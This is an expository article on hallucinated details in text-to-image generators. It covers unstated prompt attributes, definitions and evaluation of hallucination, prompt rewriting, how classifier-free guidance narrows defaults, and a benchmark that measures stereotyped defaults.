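# Hallucinated details in text-to-image generation and prompt rewriting as a remedy

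## What a prompt leaves unstated and what counts as a hallucinated detail

A text-to-image model, or generator, produces an image from a written description called a prompt. Most prompts are short, and an image has to show far more than a short text specifies, so the generator fills in the rest. Some of these added details are called hallucinations. A common remedy is prompt rewriting, in which a person or a language model changes the prompt before the generator produces the image.

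The prompt "a bicycle against a wall with a bag on it" is easy to read, but anyone drawing it would need to know the bag's size and colour, which side of the bicycle it hangs on, and whether it goes on the rear rack, the handlebars or the saddle. The bag might not even be on the bicycle, since "it" could refer to the wall. Side, size, colour and placement are unstated attributes, meaning visible properties that the prompt does not fix. A prompt is underspecified when it leaves open properties that the image must show.

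A rewritten version could fix them one at a time:

- One bicycle leans against a red brick wall, with its front wheel toward the right edge of the image.
- One bag hangs from the bicycle's rear rack.
- The bag is on the side of the bicycle that faces the viewer.
- The bag is dark green.
- The bag is about half as tall as the rear wheel.

The wording refers to the viewer because "on the right" would be ambiguous. The side facing the viewer is the bicycle's own right side, but a bag on the rear rack appears in the left half of the picture. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) discuss the same ambiguity in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, using the example of a house that has "a tree to the left of it", where left can be the viewer's or the house's.

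Structured rewriting splits a prompt into separate clauses, labels or fields that each specify one thing. Free expansion lengthens the prompt with descriptive prose instead.

### From prompt to image

In some systems, a language model first rewrites the user's prompt, and many commercial products do this automatically. A text encoder then converts the text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and an image generator uses them to guide the picture it produces. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) describes this combination of encoder and generator as the common design of modern systems. The generator may be a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, or an autoregressive model, which predicts pieces of the image one after another. Abdoli and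 colleagues point out that neither design has an explicit place for a discrete constraint such as "exactly four objects". Neither has a field for an unstated detail, such as which side a bag is on, that stays empty until someone specifies it.

How a model fills in unstated attributes can be partly observed during generation. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to read the internal activations of a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, partway through generation and answer questions about the finished image. Many of the questions concerned details the prompt didn't specify. For the prompt "capital letter a", one question was what colour the letter is, and the answer was dark green. On 3,000 such questions, answers about colour, texture and clothing improved a lot between step 6 and step 21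 of a 28-step process, while answers about the placement of objects, the lighting and the viewpoint improved relatively little.

For the bicycle, that suggests the generator fixes the bag's position before its colour. The evidence is not conclusive, because a wrong answer at step 6 may mean either that the colour was not yet determined or that it was already there and the reading model failed to extract it.

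### What a sentence can omit and a picture cannot

Hutchinson and colleagues observe that descriptions and pictures leave out different things. A sentence about a carpet need not mention its texture or where the light comes from. Writers omit such details, which the authors call unmarked defaults, because they are ordinary. Other gaps come from words of degree, such as "tall" in "a tall person", and from unnamed objects that an event implies, such as whatever a monkey uses to cut a cake. A picture has to show something for each of these missing details.

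An image can leave some details open by blurring a background, reducing a person to a stick figure or turning the person's face away. Hutchinson and colleagues call this approach "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", meaning that the image should be about as unspecific as the text. A black-and-white photograph of the bicycle would leave the bag's colour open. But the prompt did not ask for black and white either, and the photograph would still show the bag hanging in a particular place.

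The paper describes turning a verbal ambiguity into a visual one as often extremely difficult, or impossible. It presents "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out" as more promising. In this approach, the system returns several images that differ wherever the prompt is open. Four images of a bicycle, each with a different bag, would at least show the user that the bag was a guess. A single image gives no such hint, because the parts the user asked for and the parts the generator made up look equally definite.

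### Competing definitions of hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" for several different failures, and their results are easy to misread without knowing which one they measured.

*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) uses "hallucination" only for what a generator adds beyond the prompt because of its own built-in associations. It sorts these additions into attributes, relations and objects. An attribute hallucination gives a requested thing a property the prompt doesn't mention, as when "a wedding cake" always yields a tall, tiered, white one. A relation hallucination connects two things that the prompt only lists, as when "a man and a dog" becomes a man walking a dog on a leash. An object hallucination adds an extra thing, such as oranges in "a bowl of apples". In the bicycle picture, brown leather on the bag would be an attribute hallucination and a cat on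 the saddle an object hallucination. A bag strapped to the handlebars is closest to a relation hallucination, though the prompt states a looser relation ("on it") that the handlebars satisfy.

The paper is a short position paper without measurements, and its definitions need some revision. Its examples use words like "always" and "consistently", but its formal conditions don't require repetition. An attribute counts as hallucinated if the prompt does not imply it. The bag has to have some colour, so by that test practically every colour picture of it contains a hallucination. The condition for objects is even broader and covers anything in the image that the prompt does not specify, which would include the bicycle's pedals.

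A hallucinated detail is a specific detail in the image that the prompt neither states nor implies. If the prompt asks only for a bicycle, brown leather in the image is hallucinated, but pedals are not, because a bicycle implies them. Hallucinated details are very common under this definition, and whether any one of them is a fault is a separate question.

Misalignment, by contrast, is an error in which the image contradicts or omits something the prompt states, such as a red bag where the prompt asked for a green one. *InfiHall-Bench* (Qiao, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark, uses "hallucination" for this kind of error. Its 411 prompts combine five kinds of stated requirement: attributes, spatial relations, actions, parts of objects and the overall scene. One prompt asks for a man on a sidewalk who carries a folded chair behind a bicycle with a basket on the front. The generator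 Infinity-2B drew the sidewalk, the man, the bicycle and the basket correctly, but the man appears to be pushing or riding the bicycle, and the chair is not clearly in his hands. Because the prompt stated what the man should be doing, these errors are misalignment rather than hallucinated details in the sense above.

During quality control, Qiao and colleagues revised or removed prompts in which a relation had more than one reasonable reading, as in "a bag on it". The benchmark therefore reveals little about how generators fill gaps, but its scores suggest that rewriting a prompt to close those gaps may not be enough. Infinity-8B, a larger version of the same generator, scored 96 out of 100 on the overall scene but 57 on stated spatial relations. FLUX.1-dev, which had the best overall score among the models without extra training, scored 54 on spatial relations. If a rewritten prompt states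 which side the bag hangs on, the generator no longer has to guess, but it may still put the bag on the wrong side. That error would be a misalignment instead of a hallucinated detail, and the user could at least check it against the prompt.

"Hallucination" can also mean factual error, such as a famous bridge with the wrong number of towers. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) calls this "factuality hallucination", which the I-HallA benchmark targets, and separates it from "faithfulness hallucination", a mismatch between image and prompt. Neither label quite fits a brown bag when the prompt didn't specify the bag's color. An older scheme, from *Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Qin, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), puts extra and missing objects in one category, so the category's total cannot show whether a generator adds too much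 or leaves too much out.

### When filling a gap is an error

One objection is that filling gaps is the generator's job. Someone who types a six-word prompt can't reasonably complain that the finished picture contains details the prompt didn't mention, and many users want the generator to add them.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) train generators with automatic rewards, one of which goes down when an image contains unwanted additions. Applying that penalty to every prompt would penalize good images. For example, if a prompt asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, adding a woman or some flowers by the roadside is a legitimate creative choice. They therefore had a language model label each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and applied the penalty only to the strict ones. To check the labels,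 two of the authors labelled 400 prompts without seeing the model's answers. Their labels matched the model's on whether a prompt was strict 89.5% of the time. That is decent agreement, but for about one prompt in ten they disagreed with the model about whether the user wanted literal treatment.

An invented detail can still be an error, most clearly when it contradicts what the user had in mind. If the picture is for a notice about a stolen bicycle with a black bag, a brown bag is wrong even though the prompt never mentioned colour. Neither the generator nor a later evaluator can tell this from the prompt alone.

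A detail can also be wrong about the thing the picture represents. In *Trustworthy Medical Imaging with Large Language Models*, Das, Sakib and Ahmed (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a chest X-ray of a patient with pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. The fluid can collect on the left, the right or both sides, and the prompt did not specify. Both systems drew it on the right. When asked for a scan of a patient with a kidney cyst, GPT-4o put the cyst in the left kidney and Gemini put it in the right. Any of these images could pass as an illustration of the condition. But if the image is meant to show a particular patient, the invented side has a roughly even chance of being wrong, and nothing in the image marks it as a guess.

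The remaining circumstance is repetition. Das and colleagues worry that trainees who always see the fluid on the right will come to expect it there. The fault would then lie in the collection, not in any single image. Their evidence for repetition is thin because they show only one X-ray from each system, and two X-rays would match half the time if each system picked a side at random. A generator's default is the value it usually draws for an unstated attribute, and establishing a default takes many images generated from the same prompt.

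### How evaluators score faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well an image shows what the prompt asks for. The standard automatic way to measure it is question-based scoring, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, set out in a form that later benchmarks still follow. A language model picks out the elements of the prompt. For "a photo of three dogs" these are "photo", "three" and "dogs". It writes two questions about each element, one with the answer yes ("are there three dogs?") and one with the element itself as the answer ("how many dogs are there?"). A separate question-answering model then tries the questions on the prompt, and the procedure discards any on which the two models disagree. Finally a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, answers the surviving questions by looking at the generated image. The score is the share of its answers that match the expected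 ones:

faithfulness = correct answers ÷ number of questions

A score of 1 means that every answer was correct. The method's scores matched human judgements more closely than the then-popular similarity score did, with a rank correlation of 0.60 against 0.33.

That similarity score, from *CLIPScore* (2021), works without questions. It uses CLIP, a pair of encoders that turn images and texts into vectors of the same kind, so that the vectors for an image and its caption point in similar directions. The raw score is the cosine of the angle between the image vector *v* and the text vector *t*, (*v* · *t*) ÷ (‖*v*‖ ‖*t*‖). This single number covers the whole image. Hu and colleagues criticise it because CLIP is poor at counting and at working out how parts of a scene fit together. The score also cannot distinguish an unrequested cat on the saddle from a change of background, since either might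 lower the cosine slightly.

Question-based scoring is much more informative about the things its questions cover. For the bicycle prompt, the questions would be whether there is a bicycle, a wall and a bag, and whether the bag is on the bicycle. An image would get full marks with a green bag on the rack or a brown bag on the handlebars, even if it also added a dog and a street lamp. Hu and colleagues took the idea from research on text summaries, and they treat the prompt as a summary of the image, which is allowed to leave things out. Because every question comes from the prompt, even a longer or cleverer list would not check details the prompt doesn't mention. This is why Kasaei and Rohban call such scores only a lower bound on evaluation. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) also criticizes these protocols for requiring everything mentioned in the prompt to appear in the image, even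 when the prompt doesn't call for it to be shown.

Once structured rewriting adds "the bag is dark green" to the prompt, the checklist includes a question about the bag's colour.

An evaluator has to start from the image to catch additions that no clause covers. Abdoli and colleagues did this with four commercial systems and 48 difficult prompts. One language model was given the prompt and the finished image and wrote the grading criteria, including criteria for things the generator might have added on its own. A different model then selected the criteria that applied. Across the 48 images from each system, the graders recorded an invented element 9 times for Gemini 3 Pro Image, 12 times for Ideogram 3.0 and 15 times for Hunyuan 3.0. Invented elements were not among the three most frequent additions for FLUX.2.

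These counts show that current systems still add unrequested things when prompts are long and detailed. They are less reliable for ranking the systems, because each image had its own criteria, written by a model that could already see what had gone wrong. The graders also looked only for additions such as extra objects and signs, so they would not have counted an arbitrary choice of colour or side for a requested object.

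### How prompt rewriting began

The first learned prompt rewriters were designed to make images more attractive rather than to reduce hallucinated details. *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Hao, Chi and colleagues, 2022) describes Promptist, a small language model trained to add the strings of style words that users of Stable Diffusion, a generator released that year, had found improved their results. Promptist first learned from about 90,000 prompts written by experienced users. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded images rated attractive by an automatic scorer and penalized images that drifted too far from the user's words.

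The model rewrites "A rabbit is wearing a space suit" by adding "digital Art", the name of a popular illustrator and a reference to an art website, but it leaves the colour of the suit and the position of the rabbit unspecified. It learned to do this because the relevance term in its reward reached its maximum at a CLIP similarity of 0.28, and beyond that point only a higher aesthetic score could increase the reward. On one set of real user prompts, rewriting raised the aesthetic score from 5.47 to 6.26, while similarity to the original prompt fell from 0.28 to 0.26. The paper treats 0.26 as relevant enough, and human raters generally preferred the new images for their looks. The experiment did not test whether rewriting reduces hallucinated details.

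A year later, Betker, Goh and colleagues (2023) took up missing details in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the paper on OpenAI's generator DALL-E 3. They blamed the captions used to train generators. People who caption pictures on the web name the main subject but tend to omit where objects are, how many there are, and their size and colour. The bicycle prompt leaves out nearly the same details. Betker and colleagues built a captioning model that writes long descriptions, ran it over their training images, and trained DALL-E 3 on a mixture of 95% synthetic captions and 5% original ones.

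Training on long descriptions created a new difficulty with short prompts, because generators do poorly on inputs unlike their training data. The solution was to have GPT-4, a language model, expand short prompts into long ones, a step called "upsampling". OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes the same arrangement in ChatGPT, where GPT-4 talks with the user and writes the prompts for the image model.

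Expansion helped DALL-E 3 draw what users had asked for. On DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, it drew 70.4% of the short prompts correctly and 81.0% after expansion. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, which were not trained on the new captions, gained only about three and four points respectively. That fits the explanation about training data, although DALL-E 3 also differed from them in other ways. Even with expansion, DALL-E 3 often failed on phrases like "to the left of", because the captioning model was unreliable about the positions of objects.

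The same expansion also adds details that the user did not ask for. One of the worked examples that Betker and colleagues gave GPT-4 starts from a request to draw a frog playing dominoes. The expanded version puts the frog in a jacket and jeans at a table with a green cloth, in a forest, playing against an elderly raccoon. Such additions could not have hurt the test results, because the model that judged the DrawBench images compared them with the original short prompts and was instructed to ignore objects that the prompt had not mentioned.

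Current rewriters can be more restrained. Under the instructions printed in *Lens* (2026), a report on a recent generator, the rewriter must not change anything the user explicitly described and should leave sufficiently detailed prompts mostly unchanged. The five bicycle clauses would probably pass through intact. For shorter prompts, the rewriter may add "reasonable visual details" that help make the image concrete and coherent, and a brown leather bag on the handlebars would qualify. But once those words are in the expanded prompt, a generator that draws brown leather is being faithful to that prompt, and the detail counts as correct on a checklist drawn from it.

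## Why generators fill gaps with the same few details

When a prompt doesn't specify a detail, such as the colour or position of a bag on the bicycle, generators tend to repeat the same one or two versions across images rather than vary them at random. Much of this repetition comes from the pictures and captions in the training data. Guidance, a technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely, can make it worse. Some other errors that researchers call hallucinations start in the generation process itself.

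### Defaults as probabilities

A generator learns a probability distribution over images, written p(x | c), where x is an image and c is the prompt. Each run draws one image from that distribution. Let a stand for an attribute that the prompt leaves open, such as the bag's colour. The distribution is then a sum over the values that a can take:

p(x | c) = Σₐ p(a | c) · p(x | a, c)

Here p(a | c) is the share of images that show a given colour, and p(x | a, c) describes everything else about the images with that colour. If p(brown | c) is 0.7, about 70 images in 100 will have a brown bag. The equation is useful because it separates the choice of colour from the rest of the picture, though the generator never has to compute the sum.

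The prompt doesn't mention colour, so p(a | c) has to come from the training data, in particular from pictures whose captions also left the colour out. Linguists call the omission of obvious details reporting bias, as when someone writes "banana" under a picture of a yellow banana. A generator trained on such captions learns to associate the word "banana" alone with yellow. It can learn social stereotypes in the same way, or learn to draw clocks that always show ten past ten.

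Rewriting the prompt changes the same factor. If the prompt describes the bag as dark green and the generator follows it, p(dark green | c) is close to 1 and the other colours contribute almost nothing to the sum.

### How narrow the defaults are

*GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) measured the defaults of 12 generators, which are now old. It also compared some of the generators' images with their training images.

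A language model wrote six prompts for each of 100 everyday concepts. Three placed the concept in a familiar setting and three in an odd one, such as "a cookie in a volcano crater", and none mentioned the attributes under test. Each generator made 100 images per prompt. GPT-4o answered questions about every image, such as what shape the cookie is. On a sample of 1,000 images, its answers matched the majority answer from human annotators 90.2% of the time.

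The diversity score for each attribute is its normalised entropy:

score = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v) ÷ log₂ n

where p(v) is the share of images with value v and n is the number of possible values. The score is 0 if every image shows the same value and 1 if the values are evenly spread. With two possible values, a 70 to 30 split scores 0.88 and a 97 to 3 split about 0.2.

Average scores ranged from 0.47 for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev to 0.64 for the most varied generators. Rassin and colleagues call it "default behavior" when one value appears at least 80% of the time. Depending on the generator, 39% to 56% of the concept and attribute pairs met that threshold, including one case in which 98% of the cookies were round.

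To find out where the defaults came from, they studied three early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training pictures are public. They picked out captions that named an object without stating or implying the attribute, measured how the attribute varied in the accompanying pictures, and gave the same captions to the generators. The frequencies in the generated images correlated with those in the training pictures at 0.73 to 0.88, or 0.61 to 0.72 when the prompts were newly written.

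The study's finding is good evidence that generators reproduce the frequencies in their training data. It is weaker evidence that fuller captions would fix the problem, because the study did not retrain a generator on fuller captions to see whether its defaults weakened. Betker and colleagues did train DALL-E 3 on fuller captions, but their DrawBench test measured whether images matched the prompts, not how much the images varied.

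Larger generators tended to produce less varied images in the GRADE results (r = −0.7), while generators that more often left out the requested object tended to produce more varied ones (r = 0.8). Rassin and colleagues warn against inferring causation from a comparison of 12 models that differ in many other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that following the prompt closely may reduce variety, and guidance is a plausible reason.

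### How guidance can turn a majority into near certainty

Ho and Salimans introduced the now standard form of guidance in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training, the procedure blanks out the prompt at random, so that one network learns to remove noise both with a prompt and without one. During generation, the network makes both predictions at every step. The sampler, which is the procedure that turns noise into an image, then combines them:

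ε̂ = ε(no prompt) + γ · [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

Each ε is a prediction of the noise in the half-finished image, and γ is the guidance strength. When γ is 1, the result is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values overshoot it, moving the image further from what pictures in general look like and toward whatever sets apart the pictures that fit the prompt. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives the distribution that this rule is meant to produce, which Bayes' rule turns into a simpler form:

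p̃(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)^γ

The term p(c | x) measures how well the prompt fits image x, and raising it to the power γ exaggerates differences in fit.

An invented example shows how guidance can strengthen a default. Suppose that bags are either brown or black, that the two colours are equally common across all pictures, and that images with the same colour of bag fit the prompt equally well. Given the bicycle prompt, the odds of brown to black are 70 to 30. Because the colours are equally common overall, p(c | brown) and p(c | black) are in the same ratio. With γ = 4, the odds become 0.7⁴ to 0.3⁴, which is 0.2401 to 0.0081, or about 97 to 3. For a user who makes four images, the chance of seeing at least one black bag falls from about 76% without guidance to about 12% with it.

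The result depends heavily on the assumption that both colours are equally common overall. Guidance amplifies whatever the prompt makes more likely than usual, which may not be the most common value. If 80% of all bags were brown but only 70% of bags on bicycles were, guidance would reduce the share of brown bags to about 32% by the same calculation.

Real samplers only approximate this distribution. *What does guidance do?* (2024) explains that the rule works on noisy images, and that the distribution it uses at each step is not the sharpened distribution with noise added. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) identifies a missing term that would push images apart and so encourage variety. The 97 to 3 result therefore shows the likely direction of the effect but is not a forecast.

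Guidance can skew even a nearly equal split. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested the generator FLUX-Klein-9B on prompts whose images divided about equally between two values at guidance strength γ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right, or two colours of flower. They generated images from the same 512 samples of starting noise at each guidance strength. As γ rose, one value became more common, the same one that appeared in the image the generator produced when they removed the coarse structure from the starting noise.

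Their explanation is that guidance magnifies the differences between kinds of image, but the sampler still starts from noise with the ordinary spread. It would need noise with γ times the variance to produce the full magnified variety. As a result, images that correspond to extreme noise become rare, and those near the centre become too common. The pull toward the centre levels off as γ grows, and some images with the other value survived even at high guidance. They assume, as a considerable simplification, that images made without a prompt form a single bell-shaped cluster.

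Older models show a similar loss of variety. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), raising the guidance strength of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 3.5 to 7.5 typically lowered two standard measures of diversity. Generators without a guidance setting may also be affected. Pfrommer and colleagues note that developers routinely train a single network to imitate a guided sampler, and the new network inherits any skew.

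One result from GRADE seems to conflict with this. Images that the early Stable Diffusion models generated from training captions scored 0.62 to 0.68 for diversity, about the same as the training pictures, which scored 0.64 to 0.65. If guidance turned every 70 to 30 split into 97 to 3, the generated images should have scored much lower. Pooling images from different captions may explain part of the difference. A generator could draw nearly every bag brown for one caption and nearly every bag black for another, and the combined set would still look varied. Across all 12 generators, the average score was 0.57 for images pooled from several prompts but only 0.44 for images from a single prompt.

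### Midjourney's default images

*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) studied what the commercial generator Midjourney draws when it does not recognise the prompt. It found that closely similar pictures, which it calls default images, recur for unrelated prompts. A default image repeats the subject and style of a whole picture, whereas a default is a single value such as brown.

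The researchers wrote 130 short prompts that a person might type but that Midjourney was unlikely to know. They used rare names, misspelt words, web addresses, Finnish and Tagalog words, abbreviations, and strings known to cause glitches in language models. Each prompt produced four images, always with the same seed, the number that sets the starting noise. Two of the researchers sorted the 520 images by eye and identified ten recurring pictures. One of them, "Lady-Birdhead", is a portrait of a woman with a bird where a hat would be.

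They then ran five small ablations, which are experiments that change one condition at a time:

- **Seed:** a new seed gave a different default image for the same prompt, with only some motifs in common.
- **Style:** phrases such as "oil on canvas" changed the look of a default image but kept its motif.
- **Familiar words:** in longer prompts, the words that Midjourney recognised took over the picture.
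- **Combined prompts:** two unrecognised prompts together still gave default images, but 20 together rarely did.
- **Version:** versions 6.0 and 6.1 gave very similar default images, while 5.1 and 5.2 gave more surreal or abstract ones.

To see whether default images also occur in ordinary use, Simonen and colleagues collected 6.3 million prompts from Midjourney's channels on the chat service Discord. After removing duplicates and prompts longer than 25 characters, they had 189,432 prompts and 757,728 images. They used CLIP to group the images by visual similarity, then discarded groups whose prompts shared words or had related meanings. That left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 images, just under 5% of the total. This percentage is not an estimate of how common default images are on Midjourney, because the sample contained only short prompts and the researchers chose the cut-offs partly by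 looking at the results.

None of the ten pictures from the hand-made test appeared in the larger collection, although themes such as portraits and dreamlike scenes did. The researchers expected this, because most users' images start from random seeds. A picture as specific as Lady-Birdhead therefore depended on the shared starting noise as well as on the unrecognised words.

The researchers also asked 48 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how satisfied they would be with each of four images, given the prompt. They had generated one image after replacing "raven" with an invented word, but showed participants the original prompt. This image averaged 4.9, slightly above the 4.6 for an image made from an unaltered prompt. An image with a more noticeable substitution averaged 2.6, and a full default image averaged 2.4. The raven result suggests that people will accept a substitute that looks close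 enough, although with only one picture per condition, the ratings may partly reflect how attractive each picture was.

A prompt that the generator cannot interpret does little to make one image more likely than another, so p(x | c) would move toward p(x), the distribution of images it produces without a prompt. Simonen and colleagues similarly suggest that the generator draws on generic regions of its internal space, but they could not test this without access to the model or its training data. The bicycle prompt contains only familiar words, so its brown bag has to be explained by captions and guidance instead.

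### When and where the choice is made

In a diffusion model, the starting noise largely determines which images get brown bags when p(brown | c) is 0.7. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) reports that the generator's estimate of the finished image already shows the layout, main colours and placement of objects at the first step. The probability p(a | c) is then roughly the share of starting noises that lead to value a.

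Yamamoto and colleagues trained the activation reader described earlier, a version of the language model Llama 3.1, on about 2.5 million questions and answers drawn from 500,000 generated images. To check that it wasn't guessing, they also tested it without activations and with activations from the wrong image, and it did poorly both times. With the right activations, it outperformed a vision-language model that was given the half-finished picture, especially at step 6 of 28, when many details were still blurred or invisible. They conclude that the activations contain information about the final image before it becomes visible.

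Accuracy on details stated in the prompt stayed about level between steps 6 and 21, while accuracy on unstated details tended to rise. Colour and material became easier to read mainly between steps 6 and 13, and the number of objects mainly after step 13. The main colours were visible at the first step, but the colour of one small object can emerge well after the picture's overall palette.

The researchers also adjusted the generator until the reader gave a chosen answer at step 6, such as that the image was a pencil sketch. Under the strictest limit on other changes to the picture, 41% of the finished images had the chosen attribute, compared with 17% for an existing steering method. This is evidence that the activations affect the result as well as predict it.

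The study is better evidence about details that vary than about defaults. The researchers generated only one image per prompt, so they could not measure repetition. They also discarded questions that a language model could answer correctly and confidently without seeing the image, which would remove the strongest defaults, such as the colour of a banana. They tested a single generator and used a language model to judge the answers, without a human check.

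In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of the network that determines attributes the prompt doesn't mention. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from open prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used a separate classifier to label the attribute's value in each image. They then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict that label from the activations at each layer. The probes generally worked best just after self-attention layers, where parts of the image exchange information. They worked less well after cross-attention layers, which makes sense because those layers bring in the prompt, and the prompt doesn't mention the attribute.

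A successful probe shows only that a layer contains the information, so Zaleska and colleagues altered two to four of the best self-attention layers during generation. For a person's gender, the distance between the generated and target frequencies fell from 0.56 to 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match. Altering the layers thus changed the default without changing the prompt.

### Errors that arise during generation

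In *Taming the Tri-Space Tension* (2025), Yang and Huang argue that hallucinations persist even when the prompt leaves no gap. They built 1,000 pairs of prompts and images, each with two shapes, using prompts such as "A red circle on the left, and a green triangle on the right". Each prompt matched exactly one image, so the correct value of every tested attribute had a probability of 1, and a model that had learned the distribution perfectly would make no mistakes. Yet 27.8% of the generated images had swapped shapes, wrong colours or reversed positions.

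Yang and Huang blame the generation process. In their account, the half-finished image has to match the prompt's meaning, have a correct layout and be factually plausible, all at the same time. If these demands become unbalanced, the image strays from the path that leads to the right picture, which they call trajectory drift.

Their experiment is weak evidence for the theory. They describe the model as "unconditional" and say that its training removed any external semantic signal. Such a model never receives the prompts, so it cannot follow or disobey them, and it is unclear which prompt each image was supposed to match. The errors formed three clusters, one for each demand, but the researchers had clustered them using three measures designed to track those demands. On DrawBench, their method for correcting drift raised the CLIP-based similarity score of Stable Diffusion XL from 28.3 to 29.3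 but left that of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 28.7.

Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, make a stronger case that some errors come from the generation process. At each step, a diffusion model uses a score function, which points toward more probable images. Between two common kinds of image, the true score function changes sharply and would push a half-finished picture firmly toward one of them. The learned function changes too gradually, so the picture can get stuck between the two.

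In one study, researchers trained a model on pictures that each contained one to three copies of a single shape. The model sometimes drew a triangle beside a pentagon, though no training picture mixed shapes. To prevent this, they used a classifier to identify the most likely kind of image at each step of generation and steered the picture toward it. This removed 74% of the mixtures, compared with 11% for ordinary steering toward a fixed class. On photographs of hands, where the errors included wrong numbers of fingers, the classifier method removed 45% of errors. Because the method changes only the sampling, its success suggests that much of the problem arises during sampling.

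An over-smooth score function can explain a hand with six fingers or a bag that merges into the saddle. Caption frequencies cannot readily explain these errors, because the training pictures rarely show such things. More explicit prompts may not prevent them either, since they can occur in images that otherwise fit the prompt, as Triaridis and colleagues point out. But the smooth score function does not explain why the generator repeatedly makes bags brown. Brown bags are ordinary objects, and one would expect the captions and guidance to produce them repeatedly.

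If a bag appears on the wrong side of the bicycle and the prompt didn't specify a side, the generator probably drew its default. If the prompt did specify the side, trajectory drift is one possible cause, but Yang and Huang's experiment does not establish it.

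## Requests that go against a stereotyped default

Stating a detail in the prompt does not always stop a generator from drawing its default. Qwen-Image, for example, draws a man for "a mover helping with relocation". His gender is a hallucinated detail, because the prompt doesn't mention it. When Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation" in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Qwen-Image still drew a man in every image they sampled. This error is a misalignment, because the prompt asked for a woman.

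The benchmark measures how common this is and tests whether generators follow requests that contradict a default as reliably as requests that agree with it. It also tests whether rewriting a neutral prompt can weaken the default.

### Three prompts for one scene

Each test is a triplet of prompts that describe the same scene:

- **Neutral:** "A mover helping with relocation."
- **Stereotype:** "A man mover helping with relocation."
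- **Anti-stereotype:** "A woman mover helping with relocation."

The neutral prompt shows the model's default, and the other two each add one attribute. Because the rest of the scene stays the same, a difference in results between those two prompts can't be due to a general difficulty with drawing movers.

The stereotypes come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of sentence pairs that researchers use to test language models. Many of the sentences would make poor image prompts. One pair, for example, differs only in whether Jerome or Tom is "very fast and athletic". A language model replaced the names with "Black person" and "White person" and set the scene on a running track. Both collections are in English and mostly reflect stereotypes in the United States, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

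Twelve people reviewed 100 of the stereotypes and recognised them as real in 76% of their judgements. Some triplets are still much weaker than the mover example. One contrasts a "smart" chess player with a "dumb" one, which is hard to show in a picture. Others have neutral prompts that hint at an answer, such as a person standing near a bowl of spaghetti, where the stereotype is that the person is Italian. A check with a language model found that only 37% of 300 candidate triplets had neutral prompts free of such hints.

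### How selection affects the rates

Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 candidate triplets, many of which produced no stereotyped default. They generated three images per prompt with Qwen-Image, and two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, rated each image from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype. For each seed, they then calculated which way the neutral image leaned:

lean = |n − a| − |n − s|

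Here n, s and a are the ratings of the neutral, stereotype and anti-stereotype images. If these are 4, 5 and 1, the lean is |4 − 1| − |4 − 5| = 2. A positive lean means the neutral image's rating is closer to that of the stereotype image than to that of the anti-stereotype image. The researchers kept a triplet if its average lean was positive according to either model, which left 1,831 triplets.

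The benchmark's rates therefore apply to scenes where Qwen-Image had already shown a default, and would be too high for prompts in general. Before selection, Qwen3-VL classified only about a third of the candidates as leaning toward the stereotype.

Some triplets also passed by luck, since three images are a small sample. The researchers checked this by generating new images for about 300 of the selected triplets. By Qwen3-VL's ratings, 87% leaned toward the stereotype in the original images, but 61% did in the new ones. The figure for rejected triplets was 9%, so most of the defaults are real. But the main results use the original images, so they probably overstate the defaults somewhat, even for the selected scenes.

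### Defaults on four generators

For the main results, a vision-language model classified each image as showing one of the two attributes or neither. The question did not identify which attribute was the stereotype. Qwen3-VL classified 52% of Qwen-Image's neutral images as showing the stereotype, 5% as showing the anti-stereotype and 42% as showing neither.

A second judge, GPT-5.4, found both attributes less often than the first judge did, with the stereotype in 37% of images and the anti-stereotype in 3.5%. It answered "neither" for 60%. The two judges chose opposite attributes for fewer than 1% of images, so most of their disagreements were about whether an attribute was visible. Both found the stereotype about ten times as often as the anti-stereotype.

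The researchers also ran the neutral prompts on three other generators: OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana 2 and Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3). Qwen3-VL rated the images on the 0 to 5 scale.

| Generator | Average stereotype rating | Images that match the prompt | Images returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 3.49 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 3.39 | 87.5% | 100% |
| SD3 | 3.22 | 77.9% | 100% |
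| Nano Banana 2 | 3.16 | 98.2% | 78.8% |

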